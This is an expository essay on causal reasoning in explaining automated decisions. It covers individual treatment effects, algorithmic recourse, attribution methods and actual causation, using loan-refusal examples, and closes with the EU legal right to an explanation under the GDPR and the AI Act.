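For patients in a randomised trial, this is the share who benefit divided by the share who recover with treatment. In population A it is 0.28 / 0.49, or 57%, because 21 of every 49 treated patients who recover would have recovered anyway. In population B it is 0.49 / 0.49, or 100%. The trial cannot distinguish the two populations, so it shows only that the probability of necessity lies between 57% and 100%. In general,

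max(0, (p − q) / p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q) / p)

Even a range this wide can still answer some questions. Wu and Wang (2026) point out in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that the probability of necessity expresses the "but-for" test that lawyers use. If a court only needs to know whether the patient would more likely than not have stayed ill without the treatment, the range is enough, because it starts at 57%, above the 50% threshold. If 30% of untreated patients had recovered instead of 21%, the range would start at 39%, and the trial could not settle the question.

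### Should individual effects guide decisions?

Mueller and Pearl think doctors should care about the individual treatment effect (ITE), and that data from outside a trial can reveal more about it. They imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, the results for men and women are nearly identical. A survey then records what happens when patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug.

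| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| survive in the trial with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| survive in the trial without it | 21% | 21% |
| choose the drug in the survey | 70% | 70% |
| survive among those who choose it | 70% | 27% |
| survive among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |

In the survey, 70% of men chose the drug and 70% of these survived, so 49% of all men chose the drug and survived. According to the trial, 49% of men would also survive if every man took the drug. The men who chose the drug therefore account for all of these survivors, and every man who avoided it would have died on it. But 70% of the men who avoided the drug, or 21% of all men, survived without it, so the drug would have killed them. The share of men who benefit exceeds the share harmed by 28 points, so it must be 49%.

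Among women, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. Women who avoided the drug and survived make up 21% of all women, which is also the total share who would survive without it. So none of the women who chose the drug would have survived without it, and it cannot have harmed them. With the drug, 49% of all women would survive, and those who chose it account for 19 of those percentage points. The other 30 must come from the women who avoided it, who make up 30% of all women, so all of them would have survived on it too. The drug therefore harms no women and saves 28% of them. In the earlier table, men match population B and women match population A.

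Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man faces a serious decision. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They consider a doctor who knows only that the patient is a man. If such doctors treat every man, 49% survive, and if they treat none, 21% survive. A doctor who takes "first, do no harm" to mean that harm counts three times as much as benefit would compare 3 × 21 = 63 with 49 and withhold the drug, so 28 more of every 100 men would die. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

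They also doubt that anyone could carry out the calculation in practice. It requires the trial and the survey to cover the same kind of people, responding to the drug in the same way. Even two parts of a single trial can fail to meet this requirement. In TARGET, a study of painkillers for osteoarthritis, some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two parts had almost the same design, but outcomes differed between them even among patients who took lumiracoxib.

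Dawid and Senn are right about the doctor who knows only the patient's sex. But the doctor could also ask the man whether he would choose the drug. In the invented survey, 70% of men survived when they followed their own choice, whereas 49% would survive if all of them took the drug. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) point out that Mueller and Pearl's calculation implicitly uses the patient's intended treatment, and that a comparison of averages can use it too. Among men who would avoid the drug, the death rate is 70 percentage points higher with it than without it. Sarvet and Stensrud also proved that, when the two kinds of data can properly be combined, comparing averages within such groups detects harm in exactly the cases where Mueller and Pearl's method does.

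This result removes much of the practical disagreement. The survey was useful because it revealed a feature, the patient's own choice, that divides men into a group the drug helps and a group it harms. A doctor who knows a patient's choice can use the CATE for his group to pick the right treatment, without needing the ITE. Real patients' choices, however, would rarely predict the drug's effect as well as they do in this invented example.

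### Whether an individual effect exists

This dispute rests on a question about what an ITE is. Dawid and Senn argue that it makes sense to speak of both potential outcomes only if the present state of the world fixes everything that will happen. Otherwise, there may be no fact about what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, only a probability.

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) show how this can affect a decision. A player must pull the trigger of a gun that kills with probability 1/6, or switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. The player should obviously switch. But suppose a "do no harm" rule counts a death caused by switching as twice as bad as a death prevented is good. If the guns are independent, switching prevents the player's death with probability 6/42 and causes it with probability 5/42. Twice 5 is more than 6, so the rule recommends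 keeping the more dangerous gun.

The rule goes wrong because it treats "would die only with the second gun" as a fact about the player, when it depends on a random spin. Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two snakebite antidotes, each of which fails in people with a different genetic condition. The proportions are the same as with the guns, but switching antidotes would harm particular people because of their genes. Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore suggest that anyone who wants such a rule should let potential outcomes be probabilities when the outcome is truly random for the individual.

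In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) use invented tuberculosis results to illustrate another difficulty. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics are at least as likely to help a patient as to harm them. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who always picked the option more likely to help could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

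Koch and colleagues defend rules that depend on both potential outcomes. They prove that such preferences are consistent if one ranks pairs of outcomes, including the outcome that doesn't happen, though they accept that comparing options two at a time can still produce circular preferences. They also apply the numbers from Russian roulette to cash bail. Suppose that bail would prevent 14% of defendants from being rearrested and cause the rearrest of another 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably refuse to impose bail. This shows that a decision-maker can consistently care about individual effects, but it doesn't make those effects easier to find out.

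Wu and Wang sort causal questions by the information needed to answer them. An average effect requires only the outcome rates with and without treatment, which a trial supplies. The shares of people who benefit or are harmed, and the probability of necessity, also depend on how the two potential outcomes are related within the same people. Learning one person's individual treatment effect (ITE) requires assuming that each of that person's potential outcomes is a fixed quantity, and then inferring the one that wasn't observed.

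One way to estimate a treatment's effect on one person is to use a complete causal model to infer the person's hidden circumstances from what happened, then change the treatment in the model and calculate the new outcome. Another is to assume that people keep their rank, so that someone whose blood pressure would be higher than that of 30% of patients if all of them took the drug would also rank above 30% if none did. A third method makes weaker assumptions and gives a range for the effect, which is often wide. Wu and Wang stress that data cannot test the assumptions about how a person's outcomes with and without treatment are connected. Even if researchers knew exactly what share of patients a drug harms, they would not know whether a particular patient was one of them.

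Still, it makes sense to ask about the individual after the event. A doctor choosing a treatment can do without the ITE, as Dawid and Senn argue. But the CATE does not show whether the drug caused a patient's recovery, or whether a borrower's second job caused her default.

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't assume the world is deterministic or invent hidden variables to make it so. But he argues that if our causal model includes every relevant cause, we can still assign probabilities to what would have happened. Such models of people are hard to find, but Beckers notes that they are available for many human-built systems, including computer programs and AI systems.

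### Ana's score and Ana's repayment

The bank's loan model is such a system. Ana's second job lowers her score from 0.6 to 0.4, and this effect of −0.2 is a true ITE. It needs no trial or comparison group, and no assumption about people like Ana. The second run reveals the missing outcome because the first run changed neither the model nor the record. (With a model that picks its words partly at random, one extra run would not be enough.)

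The bank cannot, however, observe the effect of the second job on whether Ana repays. It could have observed at most one of her two potential outcomes, and because it refused her the loan, it will observe neither. It also cannot get the average effect directly from its table. Borrowers with only a mortgage repay more often than borrowers with both a mortgage and a second job, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

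Suppose that the borrowers who take second jobs are the ones who are short of money, and that the repayment rates are as follows:

| Borrowers with a mortgage | Without a second job | With a second job | Who has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| short of money | 30% | 40% | all of them |
| comfortable | 60% | 70% | none of them |

The bank's form has no question about being short of money. In the bank's records, 40% of borrowers with a second job and 60% of those without one repaid, so scores of 0.4 and 0.6 are perfectly calibrated. But a second job raises the repayment rate by 10 percentage points, both among borrowers who are short of money and among those who aren't. If Ana is short of money and quits her second job, her score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while the repayment rate among people in her position falls from 40% to 30%.

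The 10 points are also an average. By the same rule as for the drug, a second job could prevent default for anywhere from 10% to 40% of the borrowers who are short of money, and it could cause up to 30% of them to default, perhaps through exhaustion. The bank's data would not show which kind of borrower Ana is.

An attribution is even further from being advice. If the bank uses a comparison group that gives Ana's second job +0.2, she may keep the job to get the loan, although the model would approve her without it. To use the attribution to decide about her job, she has to assume that it matches the job's effect on her score, and that the effect on her score matches the effect on her finances. She could check the first assumption by having the bank run the model again, but not the second, because the model contains no information about what would happen to her if she resigned.

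### Getting accepted and getting better

Recourse is advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. The simplest method is to turn a counterfactual explanation into an instruction: "You would have been approved without a second job, so give it up." But as *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) notes, recourse involves actions applicants take in the world, and estimating their effects requires a causal model.

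One reason is that changing one thing tends to change others. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1, in arbitrary units. Suppose an applicant's income exceeds their spending by 0.5. If spending stayed the same, raising income by 0.5 would be enough. But if the applicant spends half of any extra income, the increase has to be 1, and if they spend all of it, no increase is enough.

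Another problem is that a person's circumstances can change before they try again. Plečko and colleagues compare recourse to retaking an exam. A student who failed goes to the teaching assistants' office hours and tries again two weeks later. Her ability is probably much the same, but her sleep and stress levels may differ, so her second result is not the one she would have got the first time if she had gone to the office hours. The same applies to someone who reapplies for a loan a year later.

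Their third example has the same structure as populations A and B. A random half of applicants have taken a step such as a training course. Scores are spread symmetrically around 0 among those who haven't taken it and around 1 among those who have, and approval requires a score of at least 1. The course may simply add 1 to everyone's score, or it may also reverse the order, so that people who would have been 0.5 below the average end up 0.5 above it. The data would look the same in both cases. Someone who scores −0.5 without the course would score 0.5 with it in the first case and still be refused, but would score 1.5 in the second and be approved. Plečko and colleagues recommend collecting data on the same people before and after they act, which gives at least some evidence of how each person's two results are related.

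All these examples concern whether the applicant gets accepted. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance from improvement, which is a change in what the model is supposed to predict. In its example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, which would change the prediction but not the infection. Getting vaccinated would lower the actual risk. Earlier causal methods accounted for how the inputs affect one another but aimed only at acceptance, so they could recommend the cough drops.

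König and colleagues tested the different kinds of advice on four simulated datasets whose true effects they knew. In one, an employer predicts applicants' programming skill from their education and their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Both the simple counterfactual method and the earlier causal method recommended only tuning the GitHub profile, for example by adding more contributions. This got applicants accepted but left them no better at programming. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. In all three datasets where applicants could easily get accepted without improving, the acceptance-focused methods led to almost no real improvement. Their advice was also unlikely to get applicants accepted by other models that fit the same data equally well, whereas improvement-focused advice nearly always did.

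The improvement-focused advice required more effort from applicants and was tested assuming that its designers knew the correct causal relationships. The method needs a complete causal model to give advice about one individual. If the designers know only which features affect which others, the method can guarantee only an average effect among similar people, such as those who share the visitor's postcode. Ana's advice would then be based on a conditional average treatment effect (CATE) rather than her individual treatment effect (ITE).

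König and colleagues add that people may want an explanation so that they can contest a decision, rather than change their lives. Someone who learns that the model would have let them in if they came from another country has grounds for complaint, and they would not have learned this from advice to get vaccinated. For that purpose, the explanation should report the effect on the score. If Ana is told that her second job lowered her score by 0.2, she has good reason to ask why the bank penalises people for earning more, but no good reason to resign.

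Advice can also stop working when many people follow it. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, considers applicants who compete for limited places. If enough of them raise their scores, the cut-off rises too, and some who followed the advice are still rejected even though the scoring model hasn't changed. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, consider lenders that retrain their models. People who open dummy credit card accounts raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, which makes the model less accurate. After retraining, the trick no longer works. In experiments on credit data, Avasarala and colleagues found that models designed to account for these causal effects gave people less reason to game them.

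The same could happen to Ana's bank. Suppose it advises everyone with a mortgage and a second job to give up the job, and they all do. If there were as many of them as comfortable borrowers with only a mortgage, half of the people in the "mortgage only" row would now repay at a rate of 30% and half at 60%. The average would be 45%, so after retraining, the bank would refuse everyone in the row. Ana would have lost the wages from her second job and still not have a loan, and the comfortable borrowers, whose circumstances had not changed, would no longer get one either.

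## Which factor caused this particular decision

The bank can run its model again to find out what Ana would have scored without her second job. This test does not always identify what caused a decision, because a factor can cause a decision that would have been the same without it. Another, older question is whether a general law, especially a statistical one, can explain a single event.

### Can a statistic explain one event?

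The philosopher Carl Hempel thought a statistical generalization can explain a single event if it shows that the event was to be expected. In one of his examples, John Jones takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection and recovers quickly, as nearly all such patients do. Under Hempel's inductive-statistical model, these facts explain Jones's quick recovery because they made it highly probable. If fewer than half of patients on penicillin recovered quickly, the model would not explain his recovery, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*.

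But Jones may have a penicillin-resistant strain, and patients with that strain rarely recover quickly. The facts about him then support opposite expectations, which is the reference class problem again. Hempel responded with the requirement of maximal specificity, under which an explanation must use the narrowest class Jones is known to belong to, if the probability in that class is different. An explanation can therefore become unacceptable when a doctor learns more about Jones, even though every statement in it is still true.

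Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that a high probability is the wrong thing to ask for. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, but they also clear up without it. A man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills will certainly not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Salmon required relevance instead. Within a class A, a fact C helps to explain an outcome B only if it changes the probability:

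P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

An explanation then consists of the overall rate, a division of the class into groups with different rates that no further fact would split, and the person's group. The rate in that group can be high or low.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey also rejected the demand for high probability, at least for most chance events. *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (Railton, 1978) illustrates the point with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. It would be odd if we could explain a stop on red but not a stop on black. Jeffrey held that we explain a chance outcome by describing the process, and that this explanation "is the same no matter what the outcome".

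Railton adds that the chance must belong to the single case. His example is one uranium nucleus that decays within a short interval, although such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average. According to nuclear physics, every such nucleus has a small chance of decaying in that time. Railton explains the decay by deriving this chance, stating that this was such a nucleus, and noting that it did decay. Nobody could have expected the decay, and the explanation doesn't imply that anyone could. The explanation also doesn't need to meet a requirement of maximal specificity, because it only has to be true. If physicists discovered two kinds of uranium nucleus with different chances, a law that gave all of them the average chance would be false.

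### What would explain Ana's refusal

The bank's model involves no chance, so Hempel could use the stricter form of his theory, in which the event follows from a law with certainty. Everyone with a second job and a mortgage scores 0.4, the bank refuses everyone below 0.5, and Ana has both. But a law about everyone with a second job, a mortgage and a library card would satisfy the theory just as well, even though the card makes no difference to the score.

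Salmon's account leaves out the library card. If applicants are spread evenly over the four rows of the table, the bank refuses half of them. It also refuses half of those with a second job and half of those with a mortgage, so neither fact is relevant by itself, but together they determine the decision. The bank approves everyone who has exactly one of the two and refuses everyone else, and Salmon's explanation would place Ana in the refused group. This explanation summarizes the rule accurately and includes the combined effect that her attributions did not show.

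Jeffrey made an exception for practically certain outcomes. He accepted an argument from a law as an explanation of such an outcome if the argument cites causes rather than symptoms. Ana's postcode would be only a symptom if it predicted refusals well because people with mortgages live in certain areas.

Railton would want an explanation to show how the outcome came about, not only cite a correct law. A falling barometer predicts bad weather, and falling air pressure explains it better, but we still want to know how the pressure changes the weather. Ana's explanation should therefore describe how the program turned her two entries into 0.4 and compared that number with the cut-off. Refusal rates would not explain the decision, because the program did not decide by chance, and "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance".

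These accounts differ more sharply over repayment. Suppose the bank estimates that a borrower with Ana's record has a 40% chance of repaying. It lends to her by mistake, and she repays. Hempel's model offers no explanation. For Salmon, provided that no further fact about her changes the rate, the facts that put her in the 40% group would explain her repayment, and would have explained a default equally well. Railton would accept the 40% only if it were a real chance in her circumstances, and not just the repayment rate of a mixed group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more modest reading, on which such figures explain why one group has a higher rate than another, but not why a particular member repaid or defaulted. That seems the safest reading for the bank, because it has no evidence that 40% is this borrower's own chance of repaying.

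### Causes in general and the cause in one case

"Late payments cause refusals" is a claim about a type of event, while "Ben's late payments caused his refusal" is a claim about an actual cause. Cartwright, in *How Can We Know What Made the Ratman Sick?*, argues that we cannot simply infer the second claim from the first. If a factor raises the probability of an outcome in a suitable group, it can cause that outcome. But in a particular case, another cause may also have been present and may have produced the outcome instead.

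An actual cause may lower the probability of its effect. Cartwright adapts an example of Salmon's in which a coin toss decides whether a strongly or a weakly radioactive element goes into a box. The strong one has a 90% chance of emitting a particle in the time allowed, and the weak one has a 10% chance, so the chance before the toss is 50%. Putting in the weak element lowers it to 10%. If a particle appears anyway, the weak element produced it, because the box contains nothing else.

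A cause also does not have to change the outcome. Cartwright imagines a trainee assassin who shoots a president while an experienced assassin stands ready to fire if the trainee does not. The president would have died either way, but the trainee's shot was the cause. Counterfactual explanations can miss causes of this kind.

### Two reasons, each enough

Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has late payments or a short credit history, and Ben has both. Changing either entry alone would not get him the loan, because the lender would still refuse him for the other. A test that changes one entry at a time therefore finds that neither matters. A search for counterfactual explanations does better, because it finds that Ben would get the loan if both entries changed.

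To calculate Shapley values, we count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and start from an applicant who has neither of Ben's two problems. We then substitute Ben's entries one at a time. The first problem entry raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets a value of ½.

A more lenient lender might refuse only people with both problems. The entry that goes in second then makes the whole difference, and each again gets ½. Ben's attributions are the same for both lenders, although he could get a loan from the lenient one by solving either problem and from the strict one only by solving both. Any method, not just Shapley values, has to give ½ to each entry if it treats interchangeable entries alike and its numbers add up to the total, because under both rules the two entries are interchangeable and the total is 1.

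The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the most influential definitions of actual causation. Under their original definition, a factor can count as a cause if it would make a difference were other facts changed. If Ben's history were long, his late payments would determine the decision, so they count as a cause. His short history counts for the same reason. To avoid counting too many factors, the definition also requires that the factor still produce the outcome when other variables along the causal path are restored to their actual values.

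Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made the definition stricter. One may now hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. As *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) sets out, X = x caused an outcome only if there are other variables W such that

- with X = x and W at its actual values, the outcome occurs;
- with X = x′ and W at its actual values, it does not.

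The cause must also contain nothing unnecessary. Ben's history was in fact short, so removing his late payments alone doesn't change the decision, and neither problem is a cause by itself. Removing both does change the decision, so the pair is the cause. Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the earlier ones, as in this example.

I don't think Ben should have to choose between these verdicts. He is better off knowing that, under the lender's rule, either problem was enough for a refusal, and that he had both. "Your late payments caused the refusal" could lead him to expect a loan once he has cleared them, while "the two together caused it" could suggest that the lender needed both problems to refuse him.

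Ana's refusal is an easier case. Removing either her second job or her mortgage would have got her the loan, so both definitions count each as a cause.

### The same rule, checked in order

The strict lender now rewrites its program to save time:

1. If the applicant has late payments, refuse and stop.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a short history, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Every applicant gets the same decision as before. But the program stops once it finds Ben's late payments, so it never reads his credit history. His late payments now correspond to the trainee's shot, and his short credit history corresponds to the second assassin, who never fired.

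The Halpern-Pearl definitions can reflect this if the causal model includes the steps of the program. In Ben's case, the second check did not refuse him, because it never ran. If we hold that fact fixed and remove his late payments, the program no longer refuses him, so the late payments were a cause. Changing his credit history makes no difference, no matter which actual facts we hold fixed. Under both the original and modified definitions, then, his late payments caused the refusal and his short history did not.

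This reasoning is slightly artificial because it relies on a run that the program could never produce, in which Ben has no late payments and a short history, yet the second check does not refuse him. The result also depends on how one describes the program. If the causal model contains only the two entries and the decision, there is no second check to hold fixed, and both definitions give the same results as they did earlier.

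A method that uses only the program's inputs and outputs cannot detect the new order. Shapley values, LIME, anchors and counterfactual explanations will be the same for both versions if the settings are the same. Integrated gradients will also be the same. If we extend the rule to fractions as in Ana's table and start from an applicant with neither problem, each of Ben's problems gets ½ in both versions.

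The 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients requires attribution methods to satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks must get the same attributions if they return the same output for every input. Training can produce networks that differ internally but compute the same function, so without this requirement, attributions could depend on unimportant details.

Implementation invariance helps Ben plan. He needs to solve both problems whichever version the lender uses, and it would be confusing if his explanation changed because a programmer had made the code faster. Invariance also makes it harder for a lender to hide a reason. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has late payments or is over 60, and checks late payments first. An explanation that named only the actual cause would never mention age to an applicant over 60 with late payments. Examining the whole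 rule would show that age alone was enough to refuse that applicant.

Implementation invariance is a defect when we want to know how this refusal came about. Suppose a clerk entered Ben's late payments by mistake. In the version that checks late payments first, the false entry produced the refusal, and nobody has yet assessed Ben on his real record. The lender may say, perhaps correctly, that it would have refused him anyway, but that is a prediction about a check that never ran. Ben's case would not reveal a fault in that check. Anyone repairing the system needs to know which parts of it were involved.

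The axiom is therefore reasonable for explaining how the score depends on the record, but too restrictive for explaining how the program reached a particular decision. Two programs can compute the same function and reach the same decision in different ways.

### Necessary and sufficient reasons

Since a single number per feature cannot distinguish the strict lender from the lenient one, some researchers report which facts were sufficient for a decision and which were necessary. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) uses two kinds of logical explanation. An abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, is a set of entries, all of them needed, that guarantees the decision whatever the other entries are. It resembles an anchor without exceptions. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of entries that could alter the decision if changed.

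For Ben, the different approaches give these results:

| | Either problem is enough | Only both are enough | Either is enough, late payments checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Sufficient reasons | late payments; short history | both together | late payments; short history |
| Smallest changes | both together | late payments; short history | both together |
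| Original Halpern-Pearl | each is a cause | each is a cause | late payments only |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | the pair is the cause | each is a cause | late payments only |

Sufficient reasons and smallest changes distinguish the strict lender from the lenient one. Ben can also learn from them what he would have to do. They fail only in the last column, because they depend on the rule and not on the steps of the program.

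Marques-Silva and colleagues also show how far attributions can depart from sufficient reasons. In one of their models, two yes/no features produce these outputs:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | −0.5 |
| no | yes | 1.5 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

When both features are yes, feature 1 guarantees an output of 1, and feature 2 makes no difference as long as feature 1 stays at yes. Yet against a comparison group spread evenly over the four rows, SHAP assigns 0 to feature 1 and 0.25 to feature 2. Marques-Silva and colleagues call such results misleading and want to replace the average output in SHAP's formula with something else. The 0.25 is correct as feature 2's share of the difference between this output and the average, but someone looking for the feature that settled the output would wrongly pick feature 2.

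A strict guarantee can also be too demanding. If a single strange combination of entries, perhaps one that no real applicant has, would reverse the decision, a set of entries is no longer sufficient, and the explanation has to grow. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, therefore measure both properties by degrees:

- sufficiency of a factor = P(decision | factor)
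- necessity of a factor = P(factor | decision)

With the strict lender and evenly spread applicants, late payments have a sufficiency of 100%. Their necessity is two thirds, because one in three refused applicants has a short history but no late payments. This "necessity" differs from the probability of necessity in the drug trials, which is the probability that the outcome would have been different without the factor. For Ben that probability is zero, because the lender would have refused him even without late payments.

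Watson and colleagues defend their definition with an invented example of 100 loan applicants, half of whom have a degree. The lender approves 5 of the 50 with a degree and 10 of the 50 without one. Only a third of successful applicants have a degree, so a degree is largely unnecessary. They argue that measuring necessity instead by the share of people without a degree who are refused, which is 80%, would greatly exaggerate the need for one.

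They are right that the 80% is misleading, but the one third also leaves out something important. Even if the lender had assigned degrees at random, as Watson and colleagues also imagine, a degree would have halved the approval rate from 20% to 10%, which neither the 80% nor the one third shows. The 80% is also not the drug trials' probability of necessity, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100% given these data.

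The necessity of late payments also describes refusals in general. It is two thirds both for Ben and for an applicant with a long credit history who would have got the loan without the late payments. Finding out what was decisive for one applicant requires varying that applicant's own entries. Watson and colleagues' framework allows this, and their program, LENS, does it by mixing the applicant's entries with other people's. LENS looks for the sets of factors that reach a chosen level of sufficiency and that the user prefers to the alternatives.

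In one test, a network trained on film reviews wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough to preserve the mistake, and replacing any one of them with "plate" corrected it. All three words were necessary for the mistake, like the two problems under the lenient lender's rule. On German credit data, Watson and colleagues required sufficiency of at least 90%. LENS met this threshold for all 100 applicants they tested, while the Anchors program's rules fell short for 14% of them.

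A factor can be highly sufficient for a decision and still be irrelevant to it, as in Salmon's vitamin C example. If a lender refuses 95% of all applicants, and refuses people with brown eyes just as often as others, then brown eyes are 95% sufficient for refusal. Watson and colleagues reply to a similar worry by saying that irrelevant factors should get low values, but eye colour gets a high value here. In some of their experiments they avoid the problem by taking the other entries from people who got the opposite decision. An applicant with Ben's eye colour who otherwise resembled successful applicants would get the loan, so eye colour would score low. This solution depends on choosing a suitable comparison group, as it did for attributions.

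LENS may also have to examine a huge number of sets, more than a million with 20 features. Watson and colleagues respond that a user's preferences can rule out many of them, and they reduced each email in a spam filter's data to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line. Preferences help decide what to tell an applicant, who may find it easier to save money than to get a degree, but they don't affect what caused the refusal. A reason that LENS leaves out because the applicant dislikes it may still have been a cause.

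Accounts of actual causation combine necessity and sufficiency in a different way. According to Watson and colleagues, these accounts share the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Late payments alone are sufficient for Ben's refusal, and removing them leaves the set empty. They therefore count as a cause even though he would have been refused without them. His short history passes the same test, as it should under the strict lender's original program.

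There is less agreement about how to make this idea precise. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account. Beckers compares twelve definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's modified one, and chooses among them largely by how well they match intuitions about Halpern and Pearl's own examples. This is a reasonable test, but it gives less guidance when people's intuitions differ, as they may about Ben's two sufficient reasons.

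When the program checks late payments first, the test has to follow the steps the program actually ran. Ben's short history could have led to a refusal only through the second check, which never ran, so it did not cause this refusal. But the lender cannot learn this by changing Ben's entries and rerunning the program, because both versions of the program would return the same decisions. The lender needs either the code and Ben's record or a log of what the program read. A neural network has no such list of checks, so an investigator would have to reconstruct the steps with methods that examine its internals, and those methods give only an approximation.

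## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

If Ana lived in the European Union, the law might oblige her bank to explain its refusal. Lawyers argued for years about whether the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people this right. The words "an explanation" appear only in its preamble, which does not bind courts as the articles do. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, wrote that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question. It did so in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

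### The phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator turned down a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she had not received enough information, but the agency gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had already complied. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

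In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. An expert in Vienna had wanted the agency to hand over its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule. The Court held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a customer could not be expected to understand them.

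The Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require it. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

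The right covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A lender cannot avoid it simply by buying scores from another company. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported an earlier ruling by the Court that a credit agency's scoring is itself the automated decision, at least if the lender's own decision depends on the score.

### Article 86 and its dates

The EU's AI Act contains a second right, which applies even if the machine did not decide alone. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask the organisation using an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The system must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider that it harms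 her health, safety or fundamental rights. Ana could therefore ask for an explanation even if a loan officer had looked at her score before refusing her.

The consumer federation BEUC, which campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc, the right will probably have limited practical effect, partly because it overlaps with the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

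Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of those who make and use them. For the systems in Annex III, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The regulation does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, or give it a new date.

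Ana's bank might still have grounds for refusing a request, because it could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules in Section 1 take effect. Ana could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators named the sections they were delaying but did not name this article.

The bank's better argument comes from the amended Article 111. For a high-risk system in use before Chapter III takes effect, the Act applies to the operator only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Read literally, this means that a bank that keeps its old model is exempt from Article 86 as well as from the postponed duties, and its customers would have to rely on the GDPR.

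### Why a good average might not be enough

These laws give Ana a right to an explanation, but they don't settle whether the bank may treat her as a typical member of her row. Philosophers of law have long debated a similar problem, the paradox of the gatecrasher, which L. Jonathan Cohen posed in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom have paid. There are no tickets and no witnesses, and the organiser sues one spectator for the price of admission. The chance that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely than not. Yet it seems wrong for the organiser to win, since he could then collect from all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who had already paid.

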